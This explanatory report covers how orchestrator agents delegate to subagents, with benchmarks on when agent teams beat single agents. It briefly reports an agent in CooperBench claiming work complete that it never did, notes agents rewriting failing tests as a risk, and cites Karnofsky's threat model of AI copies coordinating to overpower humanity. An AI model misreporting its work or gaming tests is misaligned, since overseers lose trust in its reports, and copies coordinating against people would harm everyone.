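# Orchestrators and subagents: how today's populations of AI copies are organised

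## What are orchestrators and subagents, and why call them a population?

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that interact with one another, whether they cooperate or compete. Many commercial products now use one. In these products, an orchestrator agent splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. The orchestrator and its subagents are often copies of the same AI model. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain gave Anthropic's research tool and its coding tool, Claude Code, as examples of such systems in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cited Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 subagents, in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

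### Weights, instances and agents

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. What it can do depends largely on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network affect one another. During training, developers repeatedly adjust these numbers using examples. Training is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights that it can use as often as it likes. Ordinary use, called inference, doesn't change the file.

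Models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies bill by the token. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the model has opened and whatever the model has written. A window of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, the length of a fairly short novel. A model can therefore draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and on everything specific to the current task, which is in its context.

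An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. Two people who chat with the same model at the same moment are using two instances. Both instances have the same weights, but neither has access to the other's conversation.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a request, say for a web search. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the search and adds the results to the context. The model then writes its next request based on those results, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches some limit. Bengio and colleagues use the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing as the harness. A model by itself can only write text, so it needs a harness to open a web page, save a file or start another agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global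 AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

### One request, four searches

Suppose a city official asks a research product how Lisbon, Vienna, Seoul and Toronto charge households for rubbish collection. One agent could do the whole job, but everything it opened would accumulate in a single context, so Lisbon's tariff tables would still be there when it got to Toronto.

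In a team, the agent that receives the request acts as orchestrator. It writes four assignments, one per city, and the harness starts four subagents, which search at the same time. Each might open thirty pages and send back a half-page summary. The orchestrator reads the four summaries and writes the comparison. When one agent passes a task or a result to another, it is called a handoff. The whole team acts for the official, who is the principal.

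Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, where a user can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. The comparison explains the separation better than the work, since a browser tab does nothing until somebody reads it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each subagent also sends its own requests, which count towards the user's limits. The four searches therefore keep the orchestrator's context short but still use up some of the user's allowance.

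"Orchestrator" and "subagent" are names for roles. Products also call an orchestrator a "lead" or "planner", and a subagent a "worker" or "helper". The same weights can fill both roles, with different instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build their own agents, shows how to give a subagent a shorter list of tools, so that an agent that reviews documents can read them but not change them. It also shows how to give a subagent a different model from the orchestrator's, so a team of agents is not always a team of copies, even when one company made all the models.

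Not every team has an orchestrator that divides the work. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 Heavy, a product of Elon Musk's company xAI, runs several instances on the same task in parallel rather than giving each a separate part. Other teams are flat, meaning that no agent has authority over the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game. In the baseline version, they told the agents only to form teams and work together. In another, they named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

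### What copies share

A firm needs only spare hardware to run a second instance of a model, whereas it would have to find or train a second human expert. To produce the next token, a computer combines the model's weights with a context. Combining the same weights with another context creates another instance. A server can hold one set of weights in memory and process many contexts at the same time, and when that server is full, the operator can load the same weights onto another. Computing time and the memory that each context occupies limit the number of instances.

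This makes an instance an odd sort of individual. It has no fixed location. Arbel and colleagues note that even a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. An instance can also end when the harness discards its context. If that happens to the Lisbon subagent, everything it found out about Lisbon is lost except what it reported or saved to a file, and the weights are the same as before it started.

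Copies share the same weights, and with them the knowledge, habits and blind spots that training produced. Often they also share instructions. They do not automatically share memory of the task. In Anthropic's kit for programmers, a new subagent starts with its own standing instructions, the assignment the orchestrator has written for it, a description of its tools and, usually, a file of notes about the project. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation or earlier search results, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far and has a separate context from its parent from then on.

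Agents that share weights can make the same choices without being told to. Anthropic's researchers asked a group of agents to write short fiction and critique one another's work, with no guidance on subject matter. Several agents, in several separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". According to the researchers, agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding and the underlying model, so agents that are alike in all three will tend to do the same thing. They can also make the same mistakes. Mistakes that several agents make together because they share weights, instructions or information are called correlated errors. For example, four subagents that all misread the same kind of tariff table will return four wrong figures that look consistent.

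But the copies' separate contexts are a reason to count them as many. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin ask what the unit of an AI mind might be. They observe that instances running at the same time can hold contradictory beliefs even when they display the same character. This can happen in routine work. The Seoul subagent might convert its fees at last year's exchange rate while the Toronto subagent uses today's. Neither subagent can notice the discrepancy, and nor can the orchestrator if both reports leave out the rate.

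### Why "population"?

The word "population" owes much of its force to arguments about AI risk. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems with only human-level skills could overpower humanity by weight of numbers, because whoever trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of fast copies as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

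Both arguments treat the copies as a group that can act together. Karnofsky openly asks his readers to grant, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against humans, and leaves the reasons for later. Amodei includes the ability in his definition, which says the copies can work on unrelated tasks or can all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". This assumption matters because a hundred million instances that get in each other's way would be very different from the same number acting together.

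Lawyers have a more immediate reason to ask. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2030 scenario in which a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AIs, and somewhere along the chain an agent routes the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues write that the members of such a cluster might share one goal, have competing goals, or have a mixture of both. Unless a court can decide how to count them, it cannot tell which AI did the harm, and it may struggle to find the person responsible.

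Calling AI copies a "population" already favours one view of what an AI self is, because it counts each instance separately. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI's character, recounts a scheme with six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: around the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, or the whole system including its scaffolding. Someone who draws it around the weights would count a million copies of one model as a population of one.

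### Three models and five tests

There are at least three ways to think about such a group, and each borrows from something more familiar. ("Model" here means a way of picturing a thing, as in a model of the economy, and has nothing to do with language models.)

On the workforce model, a population of AI copies behaves like the staff of a firm, carrying out goals set from above. Arbel and colleagues use this model when they propose companies in which an AI "manager" grants limited permissions to subordinate AIs. The model allows for some disloyalty. Economists have long studied the principal–agent problem, which arises when someone who acts for another has their own aims and knows things the other does not. Firms supervise their staff partly for that reason. But on this model, an employee who pursues private ends is still departing from how the firm is supposed to work.

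The polity model treats the population as a political community whose members have different aims and must settle conflicts and rules among themselves, with no one at the top whose goals decide the matter. Epoch AI's essay anticipates something like this, with agents from different laboratories that have competing interests. Amodei's "country" also suggests a polity, although his definition compares the AI to "a smart employee" too, which suggests a different model.

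On the single-agent model, the population behaves like one agent acting in many places at once, and each instance is more like a part of that agent than a colleague. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a related philosophical view, that one "helpful assistant" mind is present on every server that runs a given language model.

Five questions distinguish the three models: where the goals come from, whether members' aims can diverge, whether members last beyond the task, how independent their errors are, and how things typically go wrong. Persistence matters because experience, reputation and promises are of little use to a member that ends with the task. Independence of errors determines how useful a second opinion is.

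| Test | Workforce model | Polity model | Single-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the goals come from? | From above: the principal sets them and managers pass them down | From the members, who bargain over common rules | From one source that every instance shares |
| Can members' aims diverge? | Yes, within limits that supervision enforces | Yes, as the normal condition | No; instances differ only in what they know |
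| Do members last beyond the task? | Yes; staff stay on and gain experience | Yes; members have to go on living together | The agent lasts, while any one instance is dispensable |
| Are their errors independent? | Largely; a colleague can catch a mistake | Largely; members bring different information and interests | No; the same mistake turns up everywhere |
| What does the typical failure look like? | Garbled instructions, duplicated work, staff who serve their own ends | Open conflict, deadlock, domination by one faction | One wrong idea, acted on everywhere, with nobody to object |

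Differences in aims are easy to confuse with differences in information. Suppose the Vienna subagent recommends a flat fee to the official and the Seoul subagent recommends a charge by volume. If each has read only about its own city, the disagreement might disappear once they exchanged sources. Such a disagreement is consistent with any of the three models, since even one person's notes can contradict each other. To show that the aims differ, one would need two agents that have the same facts and still work toward different outcomes.

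## How does an orchestrator delegate work?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) explains in detail how delegation works in the Research feature of Claude, the company's commercial AI assistant. Anthropic has since replaced the underlying models, but the sequence of steps it describes is a good place to start because later designs mostly change one or two of them.

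### One request, step by step

Suppose the city official's question about rubbish charges goes to this system. The orchestrator first writes out its reasoning about how hard the question is, which tools suit it, how many subagents to start and what each should do. It then saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The window held 200,000 tokens, and the system cut off anything beyond that. Without a saved copy, the orchestrator could lose the plan halfway through the job, including its record of which cities it had assigned.

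Early versions of the orchestrator sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers added rules to its instructions for choosing the number. Under these rules, one agent looks up a simple fact, making 3 to 10 tool calls. Two to four subagents handle a direct comparison, making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents. The official wants to compare four cities, so four subagents would be about right.

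The orchestrator then writes a brief for each subagent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first, its engineers allowed the orchestrator to give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. Copies of one model tend to run the same searches when they get the same vague instruction, so the briefs have to give them different tasks.

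A good brief for the Vienna subagent might ask for the yearly charge in euros for a household with one 120-litre bin, the date of the tariff, and a link to the city's own page. It would also tell the subagent to ignore businesses and other cities. A new subagent can't see the official's conversation with the orchestrator, so without this instruction it wouldn't know that only households matter. A brief can also include a rule for stopping. Lecture slides from UT Austin include a sample brief for a programming job that tells the subagent to stop when it has found one testable cause of the fault, or after 12 minutes.

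Next the harness starts the subagents, three to five at a time, and each can use three or more tools at once. Anthropic reported that these two kinds of parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Each subagent starts with short, broad searches and then narrows them. After each result, it assesses what it has found and what is still missing before choosing its next search. The engineers added instructions about source quality because human testers noticed that the agents kept choosing content farms over academic papers that ranked lower in the search results.

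Each subagent finishes by sending the orchestrator a condensed report. In 2025, the orchestrator waited for every report before doing anything else, so one slow search could delay the whole team. Meanwhile, it couldn't redirect a subagent that was doing the wrong work, and the subagents couldn't warn one another. Once the orchestrator has all four reports, it compares them and decides whether it has enough information. If the Seoul figure lacks a date, the orchestrator can start another subagent to find one.

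Finally, a separate citation agent receives the findings and the source documents, and looks for the passage that supports each claim. This helps with claims in the answer, but it can't recover facts that a subagent read and left out of its report.

### What condensing saves and what it loses

According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more, but often returns a report of 1,000 to 2,000. If each of the four subagents reads 100,000 tokens and returns 2,000, the orchestrator reads 8,000 tokens of reports. A single agent doing the whole job would have to read 400,000, twice what the 2025 system's context window could hold.

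A bigger context window would solve only part of the problem. Models recall information less accurately as their context fills up, an effect engineers call "context rot". This is partly because a standard language model relates every token in its context to every other token, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. One context of 400,000 tokens has 160 billion pairs. Splitting those tokens into four contexts of 100,000 reduces the total to 40 billion, and the orchestrator's 8,000 tokens add only 64 million.

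This saving repeats at every later step, because the model processes its whole context each time. If writing the answer took ten more steps, the single agent would process a total of 4 million tokens of source material, while the orchestrator would process 80,000 tokens of reports. Operators can store earlier computations to reduce this repeated work, but the old material still takes up some of the model's attention.

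The team as a whole doesn't read any less, because its subagents still read 400,000 tokens and the agents also have to write and read briefs and reports. Subagents may also duplicate one another's preparation. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a programming session in which two of four subagents worked in the same area of a program. Each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could begin. Garg concluded that tasks which need the same background knowledge should usually stay with one agent.

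Checking on subagents also undid the benefit of delegating in Garg's session. The orchestrator suggested a check, and he agreed. The tool it used fetched one subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same. Both transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context. When Garg asked the orchestrator to criticise its own work, it ranked these checks as more wasteful than all the duplicated effort. He had no token counts to test that ranking and treats it as a hypothesis. But he did see the transcripts arrive, and he came to believe that subagents are useful mainly for what they keep out of the orchestrator's context.

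In the example of the four cities, 98% of what the subagents read never reaches the orchestrator. Most of it is clutter, but each subagent has to choose what to drop before anyone has compared the cities. Suppose Lisbon's published charge covers street cleaning as well as rubbish collection, while Vienna's covers only collection. The Lisbon subagent might reasonably leave that detail out, since nothing in its brief makes it important. The orchestrator would then compare figures for different services, with no sign that anything was missing.

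Longer reports would reduce this risk, but four reports of 20,000 tokens would add 80,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context. Anthropic suggests that subagents save their full work to files and send the orchestrator a short reference to each file. This avoids a "game of telephone", in which details change or vanish as one agent retells another's findings. The orchestrator can open the Lisbon file whenever it has a question about Lisbon, but it can still miss details it doesn't think to look for.

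### What the 2025 figures measured

Anthropic reported that a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Claude Opus 4 led the team, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents, and the single agent was also Opus 4. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits delegation especially well because each company's board can be looked up without knowing any other's.

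The 90.2% is a relative improvement, and Anthropic didn't publish the two scores behind it. It could be a rise from 30 points to 57, or from 45 to 86. The team also had a much larger token budget. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Epoch AI puts multi-agent use at 3.75 times single-agent use. The result therefore doesn't show whether a team would do better than one agent with the same number of tokens. Researchers have since tested this directly.

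In a second analysis, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The engineers concluded that teams succeed mainly by using enough tokens to solve the problem.

That explanation is incomplete. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget of its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, so a better model can do some of what a bigger team does. All these figures come from Anthropic and describe models from 2025.

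### Five ways to connect agents

Research uses one of several possible arrangements. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five, which differ mainly in how information moves between agents.

| Pattern | How work moves | What it suits | Common trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | One agent writes a draft; another accepts it or sends it back with criticism | Work with explicit criteria for success | A verifier without specific criteria approves everything |
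| Orchestrator and subagents | The orchestrator assigns bounded tasks and combines the reports | Short tasks that hardly depend on one another | Details disappear as findings pass through the orchestrator |
| Agent team | Workers take tasks from a shared list and stay on for more | Long jobs with independent parts | Workers make incompatible changes without noticing |
| Message bus | Agents publish messages by topic, and a router delivers them to subscribers | Unpredictable events, such as security alerts | A lost or misdirected message causes no visible error |
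| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store, with no central coordinator | Research in which one finding redirects another search | Agents duplicate work or keep replying to each other without end |

Anthropic illustrates the orchestrator's weakness with an automated review of a program. If a subagent checking security finds a login flaw that also affects the work of a subagent assessing the program's overall design, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. Important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

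Even so, Anthropic recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator and subagents, and change the design when they see where it works poorly. This is practical advice from a company that sells such systems, and it includes no measurements comparing the patterns. Developers also mix the patterns. For instance, an orchestrator can run the whole job while the agents on one difficult part use a common store.

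### Designs in use in late 2026

In the simplest current design, an orchestrator calls a subagent the same way it calls a search engine. The brief is the input, and the final report is the result. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the Research system, recalls finding this mechanism while reverse-engineering Claude Code. Claude Code has since partly removed the wait that delayed Research. By April 2026, its main agent could run subagents in the background and keep writing code while their results came in.

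Claude Code also offers teams whose members can talk to each other. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) explains how they worked when Anthropic introduced them in February 2026. A lead agent starts several teammates, each a full instance of Claude Code, and they share a list of tasks. The harness blocks a task until any tasks it depends on are complete. A teammate that finishes early can claim the next available task, and file locking prevents two teammates from claiming the same one. Each agent has a mailbox, so teammates can write to one another without going through the lead.

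Osmani recommends such a team for a bug with several possible causes. Five teammates can each investigate one theory and try to disprove the others, whereas a single agent may stick with the first theory it explores. For riskier changes, the lead can restrict a teammate to reading files until it approves the teammate's plan. Osmani also reports that leads sometimes did the work themselves instead of waiting for their teammates, and that teammates failed to mark tasks as finished, which blocked the tasks that came next.

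Instead of private mailboxes, agents can use a message board that all of them can read. Google added a shared board, in preview, to Antigravity, its programming environment. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a command that starts a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on the board, with a verifier that checks their work. With such a board, the agent assessing the program's design in Anthropic's example of the login flaw could read about the flaw directly. But a mistake posted early can influence agents that would otherwise have reached their own conclusions.

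*ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system built to keep its agents from agreeing early, combines a board with an orchestrator. The orchestrator can create tasks, wait for them, and read and post messages, but at first it has no tool for sending the final report. The harness adds that tool only once every task has ended and every agent is idle, or a time limit has run out. When its task ends, a subagent keeps its record of the work, returns to a pool of at most 16 agents and becomes a reviewer the next time it is idle. "Searcher" and "reviewer" are temporary roles, and the harness changes an agent's instructions and tools when it switches between them. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, assigned no roles and gave their agents only a shared directory in which to communicate.

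A verifier that runs on the same weights as the agents it checks may miss the same errors they do. Another Antigravity command, /teamwork, instead uses automatic checkers, which Google calls "falsifiers". KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) reports that several agents try out solutions in parallel and the falsifiers determine which ones work. A falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator or a program that checks mathematical proofs. When agents translate a large program into another language, /teamwork tests the result against the original test suite. The agents may not change these tests, since otherwise an agent could rewrite a failing test until it passed. Such checks are only as reliable as the tests, and a comparison of rubbish charges has no equivalent test suite.

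Designers can also let subagents start subagents of their own. If every agent starts five others, the first level has 5 subagents, the second 25 and the third 125. Each level also adds a round of condensing. Suppose an agent in the middle collects five reports of 2,000 tokens, each based on 100,000 tokens of reading, and sends up its own report of 2,000 tokens. The agent at the top then gets one token for every 250 read at the bottom, compared with one for every 50 in the four-city example. When Claude Code's teams first appeared, only the lead could start teammates. Osmani explains that Anthropic chose this limit to prevent endless recursion, runaway costs and a loss of human oversight. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did let planners start further planners when it had hundreds of agents write one program.

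Cost also affects which models developers choose. The Research system put a strong model in charge of cheaper ones, which makes sense if planning and synthesis are harder than searching. Developers can now get a similar effect with copies of a single model by giving them different effort settings, which control how much each copy thinks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends low effort for uses such as fast subagents, and high effort for hard research and long unattended runs.

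### Training an orchestrator

The designers of Research steered delegation mainly through written instructions. Willison quotes an instruction for the orchestrator to start by running several subagents in parallel, typically three. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that training would replace such instructions, because a model that has practised delegating can fit the team to the task in ways no prompt writer could foresee.

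Developers can provide that practice through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a survey of this research, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) splits orchestration into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published method that explicitly trained the decision about when to stop.

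Moonshot AI's Kimi is the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator in Zhang's survey. Moonshot reported that the 100 subagents of Kimi K2.5 could take 1,500 coordinated steps in total. The next version, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A full team averages about 15 steps per subagent in K2.5 and 13 in K2.6, so Moonshot enlarged the teams without giving each subagent more steps. These are the company's own upper limits, and Zhang points out that they are not an independent test.

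The hard part of the training is working out which decisions deserve credit. If an orchestrator starts ten subagents and gets the right answer, the score doesn't show which of them helped. Giving every agent equal credit rewards even those that contributed nothing.

Training can teach an orchestrator to stop delegating, a failure that Moonshot calls "serial collapse". Early in training, an orchestrator writes vague briefs, and its subagents return the wrong things. Attempts in which it does everything itself may then score higher, so training reinforces them, and the orchestrator gets less and less practice at delegating, until it works alone even with a hundred subagents available. To prevent this, Moonshot added a small reward for running subagents in parallel, then phased it out during training so that the score came to depend on success at the task. If the reward had been permanent, the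 orchestrator could have learned to earn it by starting subagents with nothing useful to do.

The number of subagents running at once is a poor measure of success. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, records the average number running at the same time and the time saved, measured as the ratio of how long the work would take in sequence to how long it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Garg's programming session shows one way this can happen. Three of his subagents took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. In sequence they would have needed almost 25 minutes. In parallel they needed 12, the length of the slowest task, so three subagents made the work only about twice as fast.

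An orchestrator doesn't have to be the strongest model in its team. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model with only 4 billion weights that learned to direct models with 20 to 30 billion. The developers first trained it to imitate 4,470 successful runs by a larger model, favouring runs that had recovered from a tool failure. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics questions. They had tried each question eight times beforehand and dropped those on which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, because a model learns almost nothing from a question when every attempt gets the same score.

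It is unclear how far the leading American companies train their models to delegate. Zhang found that the public material on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, describes how they run agents in parallel but doesn't disclose whether the models are trained to coordinate. Written instructions are still in use. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, advises developers to set expectations about subagents when sessions start more of them than the task needs.

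## When does a team of agents do better than one, and how does it fail?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. This later experiment gave teams and single agents the same token budget, unlike Anthropic's test of its Research system. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from a design that did 80.8% better on financial analysis to one that did 70% worse on planning.

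### One agent or a team on the same budget

The researchers used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested each model alone and in four kinds of team: agents that never exchanged messages, subagents under an orchestrator, a flat team whose members debated in rounds, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's subagents could also message one another. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and the budget averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

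The changes in this table are relative to one agent's success rate. On financial analysis, for example, an orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
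| Repairs to real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting puzzles from Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

The agents' logs show why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. An orchestrator split this among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents contributed nothing, yet their messages used up part of the budget. Financial questions split more naturally. One agent could follow the news while another read a company's official filings and a third assessed its operations. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered it less thoroughly.

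Teams also have fewer tokens for each turn. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per attempt, while teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7. If a budget of 4,800 tokens is divided evenly, the single agent gets about 670 per turn and the team about 170. The number of turns grew at roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason well. That limit applies when the budget is fixed, and someone willing to pay for more tokens can run a larger team.

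Another study puts the most efficient team size higher. In tests of application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work, while the total rose throughout. These figures don't measure quality, so a team that uses few tokens per agent may still build a bad application.

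Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents brings little or no benefit. The results in the table fit this rule fairly well. On the three sets of tasks where a single agent scored above 45%, an orchestrator lowered the success rate. Below 45%, it produced a large gain on one set, a large loss on another and no real change on the third, so a team can help when a single agent scores low, but it doesn't always. When the researchers tried the rule on the command-line and software-repair tasks, it held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a set of tasks.

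The statistical support is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. One term in its regression directly tests whether extra agents help less as the single-agent score rises, and it lost significance once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The single-agent score itself remained significant, but this mostly shows that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The data also include an exception, a 5.6% gain for the flat team on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. So 45% is best treated as a rule of thumb for models from 2025. If it holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks, on which a single agent will again score low.

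Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator that checked their work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, which the researchers inferred from the tokens in the logs. They don't mean that isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Isolated agents failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Teams with an orchestrator failed at 53.7%, almost the same rate as single agents. The isolated agents were also at a deliberate disadvantage, because their outputs were joined without any comparison or vote. Checking seems to help, but by much less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

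### When the parts of a job overlap

Teams lost only a little on software repairs in that experiment, but they can lose far more when two agents have to change the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each have to add a different feature. In one example, one agent has to keep an image editable after the program saves it, while the other has to add an automatic backup whenever the program overwrites a file. The features are compatible, but they affect the same saving routine.

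Each agent works on its own copy of the program and is given only its own assignment, though it can message its partner at any time. When both have finished, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial clashes before the tests, so a pair doesn't fail because the agents indent their code differently. For comparison, one agent writes both features alone.

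| Model | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |

Larger groups did worse still. In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable when every agent has to get its part right. If agents succeeded or failed independently, the result for pairs would imply that each succeeds about 83% of the time, and a group of four would succeed about 47% of the time. The actual rate was 30%, so the agents were probably also interfering with one another.

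The agents messaged each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent a fifth of its steps doing so. Messaging reduced the number of direct clashes between edits for most models, but it made no significant difference to success. Two agents can edit different lines and still make incompatible decisions about how the program should work, and their edits then merge without any visible conflict. Incompatible designs were the main symptom in 29.7% of failures, and duplicated work in 33.2%.

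Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts and identified the underlying cause of each. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if it didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work complete with a tick beside it, but never added the code. Its partner couldn't verify this because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the program. In the remaining 26%, an agent failed to communicate at all, for example by not answering a direct question.

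The pairs that succeeded tended to make commitments precise enough to rule out a clash. For example, one agent said it would edit lines 68 to 84, and the other promised to leave those lines alone and insert its code after line 84. In other pairs, one agent proposed two complete divisions of the work and asked its partner to choose. The agents did this without prompting from the researchers, but only rarely.

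CooperBench deliberately splits each job at a difficult point and has no orchestrator that could give both features to one agent. It therefore measures the harm from a bad split more than the harm from teamwork in general. It also tested models from 2025, and newer models merged far more of their work in Anthropic's later game-building experiment.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

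Anthropic tried teamwork on a job that is much easier to divide. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects.

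With Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the group found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

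The group's main advantage may therefore have been its freedom to search where flaws were plentiful. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. The experiment can't separate these effects, because it had no independent agents that could choose where to look and spend 27 million tokens. The model also mattered a great deal, as a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. The larger search still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

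The task suited a team because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't invalidate what another agent finds. In CooperBench, by contrast, each agent's edits have to work with the changes its partner makes to the same program. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals.

Interdependent work also gets harder to coordinate as a team grows. With 16 subagents, there are 16 lines of communication if only the orchestrator needs to know what each one is doing, but 120 pairs to consider if any two subagents might need to agree. An orchestrator can pass messages between them, but their decisions still depend on each other.

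### Making a job divisible, or not dividing it

Sometimes engineers can change a job so that it divides better. When Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, it tested the result by compiling Linux. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, every agent ran into the same first bug. Their fixes overlapped and conflicted, and 16 agents did no better than one.

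The solution was to have GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, while the new compiler compiled a different selection for each agent. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that agent's selection. The agents could then work in parallel on separate failures instead of all working on the same one. This method requires a trusted compiler to compare against. It also works less well for bugs that appear only when particular files interact, since testing the files separately won't reveal them.

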